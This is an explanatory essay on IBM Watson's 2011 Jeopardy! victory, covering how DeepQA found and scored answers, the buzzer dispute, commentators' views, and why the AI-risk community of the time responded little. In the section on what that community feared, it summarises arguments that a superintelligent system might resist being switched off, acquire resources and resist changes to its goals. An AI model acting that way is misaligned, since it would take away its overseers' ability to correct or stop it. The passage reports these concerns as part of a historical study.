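# IBM Watson's 2011 Jeopardy! win and why it drew so little response from people worried about AI risk

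## What happened on Jeopardy! in 2011, and who was worried about AI at the time?

Watson is a computer system that IBM built to answer questions in ordinary English. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in a match that ran over three evenings. The win was probably the most famous success of artificial intelligence (AI) since 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A few researchers, donors and writers already believed in 2011 that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They discussed Watson's win, used it in a fundraising appeal and made it the theme of a conference, but it is not known to have led to any research programme or visible growth.

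IBM later put the name Watson on a range of other products, which have little to do with the match.

### The game and the match

*Jeopardy!* has run in its present form since 1984. Three contestants compete. The host reads out clues phrased as statements, and contestants must reply with questions. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's own account of the project, gives the example of a clue about a drug that relieves the symptoms of ADD with few side effects. The correct reply is "What is Ritalin?"

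Each of the first two rounds has a board of 30 clues, in six categories of five, and the dollar values double in the second round. When the host finishes reading a clue, a light comes on and the first player to press a button may reply. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. Players therefore need to judge well how likely they are to be right before they press.

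Players also need to bet well. Three clues in every game are "Daily Doubles", which are hidden on the board until someone picks them. The player who finds one chooses how much of their score to bet, then answers alone. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, everyone bets on a single clue.

Jennings won 74 games in a row in 2004. Ferrucci and colleagues calculated from the records of those games that he got to the button first on 62 percent of clues, against 40 to 50 percent for a typical winner, and answered 92 percent of those correctly. Rutter had won more money on the show than anyone else, over $3.2 million according to Inside Science.

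IBM and the show's producers recorded the match in January 2011 at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, before an audience of company executives and clients. They had agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound. The match was two full games, with the winnings added together. The first game aired over 14 and 15 February and the second on 16 February. *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011), the New York Times report of the match, gives the running totals, so the scores for the second game can be calculated by subtraction.

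| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 14 February (first round of game one) | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| After 15 February (end of game one) | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Game two alone | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Match total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

These totals make the contest look more one-sided than it was. Speed on the button accounted for part of the margin: when Watson was confident it could press within about 10 milliseconds of the signal, and in one round it got in first on 24 of the 30 clues. Jennings, in an essay for Slate, wrote that the fastest thumb decides games between human players more often than the fastest brain, and that a machine only magnifies this advantage. (Neither man called it necessarily unfair.)

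The second game was also fairly close until late. Jennings needed the last Daily Double to have a chance, narrowed it down to two clues and picked the wrong one. Watson found it on the next turn. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that the match might otherwise have come down to the final clue. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out before the match that one or two games, where so much depends on a few bets, are too small a sample to measure how well a system answers questions.

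Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue asked for a city with one airport named for a World War II hero and another for a World War II battle. Both human contestants wrote Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to show its low confidence, and had bet only $947. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained that answers on the show often do not match their category's title, so the system had learned to give category titles little weight.

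On the last clue of the match, Jennings wrote the correct answer and added a line from *The Simpsons*: "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." IBM gave the $1 million first prize to charity.

### How many people noticed

The match drew a large audience even for a popular programme. *Jeopardy!* normally had nearly 9 million viewers a day, according to the producers' announcement, Paramount Press Express' *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' The IBM Challenge* (2011). Next TV's *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' and ratings* reported an average national rating of 7.9 for the three Watson episodes, meaning that about 7.9 percent of American households with a television had the show on. Two days after the match, the rating was 5.7. Preliminary ratings, which cover only the larger local markets, were higher. TheWrap's *These Resulted From ‘Jeopardy’ IBM Challenge* reported that, in these preliminary ratings,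 the Tuesday episode was the show's highest-rated in nearly six years and only *American Idol* beat the Wednesday episode.

IBM's marketing staff and their advertising agency gave a much larger number, 34.5 million viewers, in a talk reported in Chief Marketer's *Watson’s Gig on Jeopardy! Helps IBM Reboot Brand*. An average of 11.5 million a night would fit both the rating and the show's usual audience, so this figure is most likely the sum of the three evenings, with many people counted more than once.

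The agency, Ogilvy & Mather, went further in an award entry on Love the Work (2011), claiming that 70 percent of the US population knew about the match and that press coverage had been worth $50 million. The agency was competing for a prize and had reason to choose generous figures, so these call for some caution. But the entry also lists appearances on most American talk shows and a ten-page cover story in *The New York Times Magazine*, and there is little doubt that the match was national news.

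According to the same entry, the agency expected Watson to remind viewers of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. To counter that fear, it spent months showing the public the researchers behind Watson and how hard their task was. Dangerous AI was part of the conversation around the match from the start, but mostly as a joke or a public relations problem.

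### The people who took the danger seriously

A few people were worried about AI at the time, and the Singularity Institute was at the centre of this group. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. At first Yudkowsky meant to build advanced AI that would be safe. The Institute later turned to the dangers such a system would pose, though Burden's history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), finds it unclear exactly when. By August 2011 its *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people.

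Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum that the Institute had set up. According to the plan, the forum had more than 100,000 visitors a month. Many of them presumably came for its other subjects, which included rationality, probability and decision theory, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people cared about AI.

The other main centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It studied large questions about humanity's prospects, and AI was one subject among several. In January 2011 it held a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of the participants. The median participant gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Many gave substantial probability to both very good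 and very bad outcomes.

For 2011, "the AI risk community" means these researchers and the donors and forum members who shared their concern. Many outsiders considered their ideas eccentric. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to civilisation, placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, both well known for predicting superhuman AI, at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

### What they feared

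The central idea was older than these organisations. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

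The community worried about that proviso. Burden recounts Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, the system would have reason to use everything it could reach as material, including people and the planet. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro generalized the point, arguing that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal.

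Bostrom added that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have good goals, since any level of ability could in principle be combined with any aim. If that is right, someone has to give the system the right goals beforehand and make sure they survive each redesign. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals stay beneficial to people even as it improves itself. The Institute regarded the theory of how to build one as an unsolved research problem and its main task.

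Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon for the Institute, reduced the case to three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion; and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. A reader can accept one of these claims and doubt the next. News of a new AI system is mainly evidence about the first claim, on timing, and much weaker evidence about whether an explosion would follow or whether anyone could control it.

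How much Watson mattered even to the question of timing depends on the distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people in the field drew constantly. A narrow system is built for one kind of task and can't do others. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. An AGI would handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, including the design of AI, which was crucial to Good's argument. Watson covered a far wider range of subjects than Deep Blue, but it was still narrow. In the first game, Jennings wrongly answered "the '20s" to one clue, and Watson then gave the same wrong answer because nobody had equipped it to register what the other players said. Goertzel (2011), who was himself trying to build AGI, described the system in his essay *Watson* as matching the text of a question against large masses of possible answer text, and thought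 a general intelligence would have to do something very different.

### Counting a response

Watson's win was clearly a capability milestone, meaning a public demonstration that AI can do something it could not do before. Whether the AI risk community responded to it is harder to answer with a yes or no, because a group can talk about an event for weeks and change nothing else. We can look for a response at five levels, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

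- Talk: members discuss the event among themselves, in forum posts, essays or meetings.
- Publicity: the group uses the event to reach outsiders, for instance in an appeal, a press interview or the programme of a conference.
- Money: donations or grants arrive because of the event.
- People: the event brings in new staff, researchers or committed supporters.
- Research: someone starts a project, writes a paper or changes an agenda because of what the event showed.

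At the last three levels, timing alone is weak evidence. Donations might have risen in 2011 for unrelated reasons, so a rise counts as a response only if something ties it to Watson. A fundraising appeal that mentions Watson is publicity, and is evidence about money only if there is some sign that people gave because of it. A response can be clear at one level and missing at another, so the claim that it was "near-absent" has to be checked at each.

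There was some reason to expect the Singularity Institute to do more than talk about Watson. It had been warning for about a decade about where progress in AI might lead. The letter that opens its August 2011 plan bases its case on a trend: "Every year, machines surpass human ability in new domains." According to the letter, an intelligence explosion could follow when the design of AI becomes one of those domains. Watson had beaten the best human players in a new domain, on national television, six months earlier. Yet the institute's stated priorities for 2011–2012 were published research, outreach and fundraising, better management and the next Summit, and the list does not mention Watson.

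## How did Watson find its answers?

Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues, according to Ferrucci and colleagues. For the rest, it searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against evidence in many ways, and combined the scores into an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. IBM called this design DeepQA, where "QA" stands for question answering, the research area that studies systems that answer a question in ordinary language instead of returning a list of documents.

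### What IBM started with

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which a team of four had developed over six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems in Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) evaluations, where it answered about a third of the questions correctly. But TREC gave systems a week to answer 500 questions, which were worded much more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues.

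The Watson team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT and tried it on 500 past clues, of which it got 13 percent right. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, did about as badly. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning would have helped both systems.

Precision, the share of correct answers among the clues a system chooses to answer, is a more useful measure than the overall score. Precision should fall as a system answers more clues, because it has to give answers it is less sure of. The team estimated that to compete with champions, a machine would have to answer about 70 percent of clues with more than 80 percent precision, taking no more than three seconds on each.

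| | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, surest answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winning contestant | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Jennings in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The human figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because they cover only clues on which the player buzzed in first, whereas IBM measured its own systems without opponents. Jennings presumably knew the answers to many more than 62 percent of the clues.

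The team first spent many months adding published methods to the older kind of system, but this had little effect. They adopted DeepQA in the last quarter of 2007. Performance jumped a few times early on, then improved steadily in small steps. By 2010 progress was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues. Ferrucci and colleagues report running more than 5,500 experiments in three years, and no single discovery seems to account for the gains.

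### From the clue to a list of candidates

Watson had no access to the web during play, so IBM had to collect its sources beforehand. The team started with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. Software then retrieved related web pages, cut them into short passages, scored how much each passage added to the original document, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

Watson first analysed a clue's grammar and looked for a word that showed what type of thing the answer should be. For example, the word was "maneuver" in a clue about a chess move involving two pieces of the same color (castling). In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words of this kind. The 200 most common covered less than half the sample, and about 12 percent of clues had no such word, so writing special rules for the common types would have left most clues uncovered.

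Watson's serious errors often came from mistaking the type of answer needed. In the first game, one clue called for a period of art, and Watson named an artist. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* noted that the correct answer was on Watson's list, but with a low probability.

Watson also had to break some clues into parts. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue whose answer was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Watson could first look for the four countries, put their names into the clue in place of the description, and then look for the one farthest north.

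Watson then sent several queries to several search engines and databases, and took possible answers from what they returned. Often the candidate was the title of a document; otherwise, software picked out names from a passage. This step produced several hundred candidates, most of them wrong. No later step could recover a right answer that the search had missed, so the aim was to have it somewhere on the list. For about 85 percent of clues, it was among the top 250.

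### Scoring the candidates

A quick check cut the list to roughly 100 candidates. For each one, Watson ran another search using the clue's words plus the candidate, and passed the results to more than 50 scoring programs.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson's search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One program counted the words the clue and the sentence shared, giving rarer words more weight. Another measured the longest stretches of similar text. Ford and Nixon scored about equally well on both. But a program that compared the logical structure of the two sentences gave Nixon the higher score, because he was the one pardoned.

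Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. Thoreau was born in 1817, which ruled him out. For a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border, a simple search favoured Bolivia because the news had often covered a border dispute between the two countries. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources put Argentina ahead.

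To turn these scores into a single ranking, Watson first merged different forms of the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model then weighed the scores and gave each candidate a confidence. IBM had trained this model by running Watson on past clues with known answers, so the weights reflected how well each kind of evidence had separated right answers from wrong ones. The weights varied with the type of clue, since evidence that helps with a factual question may be useless for a puzzle.

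The process took two hours per clue on a single processor. Most of the work could run in parallel, so IBM spread it over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to three to five seconds.

### What the confidence meant

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Watson was fairly well calibrated, although *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that it was slightly overconfident when its confidence was around 50 percent.

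Watson needed confidences that were calibrated and that also varied enough from clue to clue to help it decide which to answer. Suppose that two systems would each get 40 percent of all clues right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 40 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has no basis for choosing which clues to skip, so its precision is 40 percent however few it answers. The second always gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. If it answers only the half of the clues it is most confident about, it gets 80 percent of those right.

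During the match, viewers could see Watson's top three answers and its confidence in each. Each confidence was in effect an estimate of how often past answers with similar evidence had been right, not a share of 100 percent. The three confidences sometimes added up to more than 100 percent, even though only one answer could be right, because two candidates for the same clue could both resemble past answers that were usually right. The total could also fall far below 100 percent when no candidate had much support.

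Watson normally pressed the button if its top answer had a confidence of at least about 50 percent. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so if a clue is worth *D* dollars and the confidence is *c*, answering changes the score on average by *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D*, which is positive only when *c* is above one half.

This ignores the other players, who may score if Watson stays silent. Tesauro and colleagues worked out the effect for a human contestant early in a game. Let *G* be the gain in the chance of winning the game from a right answer, and let *N*, a negative number, be the change from leaving the clue to opponents. A wrong answer costs *G* and also leaves the clue to them. Answering is then worthwhile if

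*cG* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *G*) ≥ *N*, or equivalently *c* ≥ *G* / (2*G* − *N*).

For a $1,000 clue in the first round, they estimated *G* at 3.25 percentage points and *N* at −0.96, which gives a threshold of about 44 percent. They thought 50 percent might still have been prudent because Watson was slightly overconfident and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to its opponents.

Late in a game, Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing could change a lot. In one example, the last clue before Final Jeopardy was worth $2,000 and the leading human had $13,000. Watson would buzz at 12 percent confidence if it had slightly less than $13,000, but would need 65 percent if it had slightly more.

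### Why Watson answered Toronto

The "U.S. Cities" clue at the end of the first game shows how these steps could go wrong. Watson answered Toronto. The correct answer was Chicago, where O'Hare airport is named after a Second World War Navy pilot and Midway after the battle. In *Smartest Machine*, a set of answers to questions from the public, Ferrucci (2011) gave Watson's confidence as 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago.

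Watson's error began with its analysis of the clue, which opened with "Its largest airport" and never used the word "city", so only the category title showed what type of answer to look for. Watson gave such titles little weight because answers don't always match them. Ferrucci cited past clues under "U.S. Cities" whose answers included shuffleboard, the Erie Canal and the Emerald City. When the team reworded the clue to begin with "This U.S. city", Watson put Chicago first, with higher confidence.

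The second half of the clue, about a second-largest airport named for a battle, left out the words "airport" and "named". A human reader carries these over from the first half without noticing, but members of the IBM team said that Watson failed to do so. Watson therefore also got little help from the battle, which should have pointed strongly to Midway.

The search did list Chicago, the right answer, as a candidate, but the evidence for it was thin. The New Atlantis pointed out that no word in the clue or the category was strongly and specifically tied to the answer. At the scoring stage, Watson found more evidence connecting Toronto with the Second World War, through the city's Lester Pearson airport. This evidence was doubtful. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the match, noted in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019) that Pearson was active in the First World War.

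Toronto's location should have ruled it out, but the evidence on this was also confusing. Several places in the United States are called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports that Ferrucci thought both facts had probably confused Watson.

Several earlier weaknesses therefore led to the wrong final ranking, but the confidence estimate worked. At 14 percent confidence, Watson would never have pressed the button on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer. According to Baker, IBM's "dumb team", whose job was to prevent embarrassing mistakes, considered having Watson admit that it didn't know but decided to let it guess.

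The small wager of $947 is easy to misread as a sign that Watson had recognised a hard clue. Players bet before they see the clue, so Watson had only the category title to go on. Tesauro and colleagues explain that a separate model, trained on thousands of past Final Jeopardy categories, predicted from the title how likely Watson was to answer correctly, and "US Cities" was among the categories with unusually low predictions. Watson was also more than $25,000 ahead, with a whole game still to play, so it had little reason to risk its lead. (Rashid gives Watson's confidence as about 30 percent. This may have been the prediction for the category, not the confidence in Toronto.)

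The category title helped Watson place a sensible bet but had almost no influence on its answer, because the bet and the answer came from different models with different training.

### Was the buzzer fair?

Watson could not see or hear, so it received the text of each clue electronically, at the same moment Jennings and Rutter could start reading it on the board. It also received a signal when the light came on to let contestants buzz in. An IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the show insisted Watson press a real button, so IBM built a mechanical thumb.

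IBM argued that this arrangement was fair because human players could anticipate the light. Gondek (2010) explained in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that the best players listen to the host and time their press to the end of the last word, which can beat Watson's fastest possible reaction. Watson could only react to the light, and on some clues it had no answer ready in time.

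This is true but understates Watson's advantage. Jennings pointed out in TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* that a person can sometimes time a press perfectly, but Watson was almost equally fast every time it had an answer ready. Ferrucci largely agreed, saying that Watson could dominate the buzzer once it found answers fast enough, and that Jennings had beaten his own best opponents the same way.

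Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and both opponents all tried to buzz in, Watson would be first about 80 percent of the time against average contestants and 70 percent against the very best. If all three players were equally fast, each would be first 33 percent of the time.

They also estimated that the ten most successful players in the show's records would try to answer about 86 percent of ordinary clues and be right on about 92 percent of those. Watson's figures in 2010 were 70 percent and 85 percent. The comparison is rough, because Watson improved before the match and the records don't show every attempt to buzz in. But it suggests that Watson did not know more of the answers than Jennings and Rutter did, and might well have lost if all three had been equally quick on the buzzer.

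Like its speed, Watson's game strategy gave it an advantage unrelated to understanding clues. Watson chose its bets and searched for Daily Doubles using strategies that IBM had refined over millions of simulated games. In simulations, these strategies raised its chance of winning to 70 percent, from 50 percent with simple rules of thumb.

The practice games are a better guide to Watson's strength than the televised match, because there were many more of them. Watson won 64 percent of 73 games against ordinary former contestants. After further improvements, it won 71 percent of 55 games against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

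We think the buzzer dispute seriously weakens the claim that Watson was better than the best humans at answering the clues, but does much less to weaken the claim that question answering had advanced. IBM measured Watson's improvement over PIQUANT on past clues, with no buzzer or opponents, and it was very large.

### What Watson could not do

DeepQA could be adapted to answer more than *Jeopardy!* questions. In 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon tried it on TREC questions, and it initially got about 35 percent right. After a few weeks' work, this rose above 60 percent, better than either of the older systems designed for TREC. To adapt it, the researchers added components from those systems and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. Watson could not take on a new task by itself, even one as similar to *Jeopardy!* as this.

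The approach also suited questions whose answers are people, places or things with their own encyclopedia entries, as many *Jeopardy!* answers are, because the title of a document is then often a good candidate. *Explaining Watson Polymath Style* questions how far this strategy would work elsewhere, and says the final design of some components came from careful, time-consuming tuning. Even on the show, Watson could have trouble when the answer was not a simple name. When asked for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, it answered "leg". The correct answer was that he was missing one, and MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* observed that people know at once that a leg is not an oddity.

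Watson learned a little during a game. After each clue it received the correct answer, which helped it infer what kind of answer the category called for. Its accuracy rose by about 4 percent between the first and last clues in a category. This learning only adjusted how Watson used its existing methods.

IBM and the producers agreed to exclude clues that used pictures or sound, as well as categories in which the host has to explain how to solve the clues. In one example from Ferrucci and colleagues, the host tells contestants that each clue is a word made of two states' postal abbreviations, and that they must name the states. The clue is "Vain", and the answer is Virginia and Indiana. A person who has never seen this kind of puzzle can follow the explanation and start solving. Watson could handle rhymes and other recurring puzzles because its developers had prepared it for them, but nothing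 in the published design would have let it work out how to solve a new kind of puzzle from the host's instructions.

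## What did commentators in 2011 think the win showed?

Few informed commentators in 2011 thought Watson was close to human intelligence, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Critics who called it narrow or not really intelligent could mean that it did only one task, that it did not understand the clues, or that its methods would not lead to AGI. They often failed to distinguish these claims, although each needs different evidence. For instance, a system that does only one task might use methods that a general intelligence would also need.

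### How big an advance was it?

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, was among the most enthusiastic. He thought machines were beginning to handle language, which had until then been distinctively human. He also thought AI would inevitably evolve beyond its creators, according to *Watson: The first 'intelligent' machine?*, a round-up of press opinion in The Week. He had been predicting superhuman AI for years, so Watson probably confirmed his expectations more than it changed them.

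Goertzel thought Watson was far closer to a search engine than to a general intelligence, though he allowed that its techniques might form part of one. Wolfram (2011), in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, had made a similar comparison a month before the match. He traced IBM's approach to information retrieval, the field behind search engines: start with a collection of documents, then match questions statistically to answers in the text. (Stephen Wolfram was promoting his own question-answering product, which worked differently, so he had some reason to stress the contrast.)

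Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who had lost to Deep Blue, told *The Atlantic* that Watson was an incremental advance in how well machines understand language. He pointed out that Google also gave good answers to the show's clues, and better ones if the user simplified the clues first. Wei, who reproduced the comments in *Kasparov on Watson*, found the comparison useful. Wei thought a contestant on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* would come fairly close to always winning if they could phone a friend with access to Google on every question.

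John Langford, a machine learning researcher, was not surprised when Watson won, because he had helped someone do nearly the same thing on a quiz show about ten years earlier. The contestant phoned a friend, who typed the question and the possible answers into a messaging system. Langford's program then searched Google for the question together with each answer and reported which pairing appeared on the most web pages, and this worked. He thought a layperson might take Watson's win for serious machine intelligence, while people who worked on such systems would see a good assembly of existing techniques with several new twists.

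The comparison with Google leaves out much of what was difficult. Langford's program chose from a short list of answers that the show supplied, while Watson had to find its own candidates. A person using Google works out what a clue means before simplifying it, then picks the answer out of the results. Watson had to do both, and then assess whether its answer was reliable, within a few seconds. Wei recognised part of this, and described IBM's challenge as turning a clue into the right query. But IBM's older system, PIQUANT, also searched text for answers, and it did far worse. Kasparov's word "incremental" fairly describes how the IBM team made progress, but the total improvement was large.

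David Ferrucci and his colleagues at IBM made fairly modest claims. According to Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool*, the literary scholar Stanley Fish thought that Watson came nowhere near everyday human thought and that its builders knew this. In interviews they avoided claiming that Watson simulated human mental processes, although they hinted at hopes for the future. IBM as a company was bolder and promised a "quantum jump" in AI, according to Vice's *Our computer overlords have arrived*. Some of the criticism was aimed more at this kind of publicity than at the research. MIT Technology Review's *It's Not a Game* (2011) argued that the contest had been fun in the short term but had misled the public about what scientists knew about machine and human intelligence.

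### Did Watson do only one task?

Watson's design largely supports the claim that it did only one task. Fortune's *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy* (2011) called it a highly specialised application, and said the same of every other practical use of AI at the time. The writer Wesley Smith, whom The Week also quotes, compared Watson to the talking GPS device in his car.

Some critics doubted that Watson was a general system for answering questions. Scott Aaronson (2011), a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, reported in a discussion on his blog that almost all the colleagues he had heard from were impressed, and that a talk by one of Watson's developers was so crowded he could not get in. But he also heard great scepticism that IBM had built a general-purpose system and then thought of trying it on *Jeopardy!*. The sceptics suspected that IBM had set out to build a highly optimised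 *Jeopardy!* machine, which might someday find another use.

Commentators who said that Watson did only one task were right about its origin, since IBM developed DeepQA to win at *Jeopardy!*. They were partly wrong about how far the design could reach, because it had already succeeded on the TREC questions, although researchers had to adapt it to them. Their description is accurate if the one task is answering factual questions and people adapt Watson to each new set.

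One participant in the discussion under Aaronson's post noted that *Jeopardy!* is much more restricted than the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, but noticeably less formal than chess. He asked whether 100 or 1,000 more steps of the same size remained before the Turing test, and what the next step would be, ruling out any answer that amounted to "build a machine that truly understands". Another reader proposed a machine that could start from the rules of chess and a few basic principles and work out by itself how to play like a grandmaster. This was the ability Watson most clearly lacked, because IBM's developers had prepared it for each recurring type of clue.

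Fortune argued that narrow programs like Watson could replace workers even if AGI was decades away or impossible, because nearly all jobs are specialised too.

### Did Watson understand the clues?

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that the win did not show that Watson understood anything. In an opinion piece for *The Wall Street Journal*, he applied his "Chinese room" thought experiment to Watson. Warthen quotes the piece at length in *Just FYI*.

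Searle described a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions, in English, for manipulating them. People outside pass in more symbols, which are questions. The person follows the book to pass symbols back, and gets so good at this that the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer, simply as a computer, has nothing the person lacks. It has symbols and rules for manipulating them, but no way to get from the symbols to what they mean. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, and that Watson understood neither the questions nor its own answers.

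In Searle's thought experiment, the answers are already perfect, so his argument does not depend on anything Watson did on television. If the argument is sound, it applies equally to a computer that never makes a mistake, and Watson's errors do not strengthen it. It also cannot be used to judge how capable Watson was or what later systems would be able to do. Someone who accepts it can consistently expect computers to outperform people at every intellectual task.

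The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* surveys philosophers' many objections to Searle's argument. A common one is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the book and the boxes, might understand Chinese. Searle replied that someone could memorise the book, do all the work in their head, and still not know Chinese. Other critics say that a computer with cameras and a body could connect its symbols to things in the world. Even if this objection works against Searle's general conclusion, it gives no reason to think that Watson understood anything, because Watson could not see or hear.

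Other commentators considered whether Watson was conscious. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, liked to ask people whether Watson knew it had won and whether it had felt flushed with pride. They always said no. In his January 2012 Scientific American column, *In the Year 9595*, he describes asking Ferrucci, who surprised him by saying that Watson did know. "Because I told it that it won," Ferrucci said with a wry smile. The philosopher Alva Noë, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *More on Watson*, wrote that Watson no more understood what was going on around it than an ant understands the public health risks of decomposition.

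As Ferrucci's joke shows, whether Watson knew it had won depends on what "know" means. Watson could store the fact and give it as an answer, but there was no reason to think it knew in Shermer's sense, with any awareness of itself or feeling about the result.

Understanding can also mean grasping what a clue says well enough to answer it and to avoid nonsensical answers. The match does provide mixed evidence about whether Watson had this kind of understanding.

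Before the match, IBM's programmers told Jennings how Watson picked out the key words of a clue, searched its memory for associations, and checked the best ones against the category and the type of answer needed. In a passage quoted by Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, he wrote that these techniques "sounded just like mine". He felt convinced that his brain did more or less the same thing when he played, even though it seemed instant and intuitive to him.

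People have limited insight into how their own minds work, so Jennings's impression is weak evidence that the two processes were alike. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2015) asks whether he had fallen for an illusion that Watson's mistakes could dispel. One of its examples is the clue about George Eyser's anatomical oddity, which Watson answered with "leg." Jennings also got the clue wrong, but he guessed that Eyser had only one hand, which would at least have been an oddity, whereas Watson's answer didn't fit the question. Still, Watson did more than associate words. It could tell from the structure of a sentence that Nixon, not Ford, was pardoned. It seems that Watson extracted some of the meaning of many clues but could miss things that no adult would miss.

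IBM hoped to use Watson in medicine, and Kasparov worried about such mistakes there. He did not want to be the patient who discovered the medical equivalent of answering "Toronto" under "U.S. Cities". Chess computers, he said, play superbly in perhaps 90 percent of positions but do not understand the others at all, and can't avoid those positions because they can't identify them. He thought a human doctor may be wrong too, but is unlikely to make a huge blunder without having any doubts.

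Wei correctly objected that Watson had low confidence in Toronto and would not have buzzed in with it on an ordinary clue, which makes Toronto a poor example. The Eyser clue suits Kasparov's argument better. Watson buzzed in on that one, so its confidence in "leg" was probably about 50 percent or higher. Kasparov's concern about medicine also still holds. Watson used thousands of past *Jeopardy!* clues to learn how reliable its evidence was, and those estimates would not necessarily be reliable for patients. IBM would have had to train and test them again on medical cases.

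### Would its methods lead to AGI?

Goertzel predicted that Watson's methods would not lead to AGI, because he thought matching text was very different from what a general intelligence would have to do. Nobody could check that prediction in 2011. A reader of Aaronson's blog passed on a harsher opinion from an AI researcher, who thought the match was excellent publicity but called Watson "a giant step in a profoundly wrong and uninteresting research direction".

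Langford was more positive. He did not think Watson could pass for a person in open conversation, but he thought this kind of research was heading the right way, because a machine that could pass would probably need to answer questions on any subject. He also expected useful applications within a few years in fields with a limited range of questions, particularly because Watson could detect when it didn't have a good answer.

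Several commentators estimated how far away AGI was. Fortune put it at least decades off and said it might be unachievable. Shermer thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. He had recently heard the neuroscientist Christof Koch explain that researchers had mapped the entire nervous system of a roundworm but still had no idea how the worm "thinks". Shermer reasoned that if they couldn't explain a worm, they could not yet reproduce a human mind in a computer. He also distrusted forecasts that placed a momentous event within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kurzweil had predicted that machine intelligence would exceed that of all humanity a billion times over by 2045.

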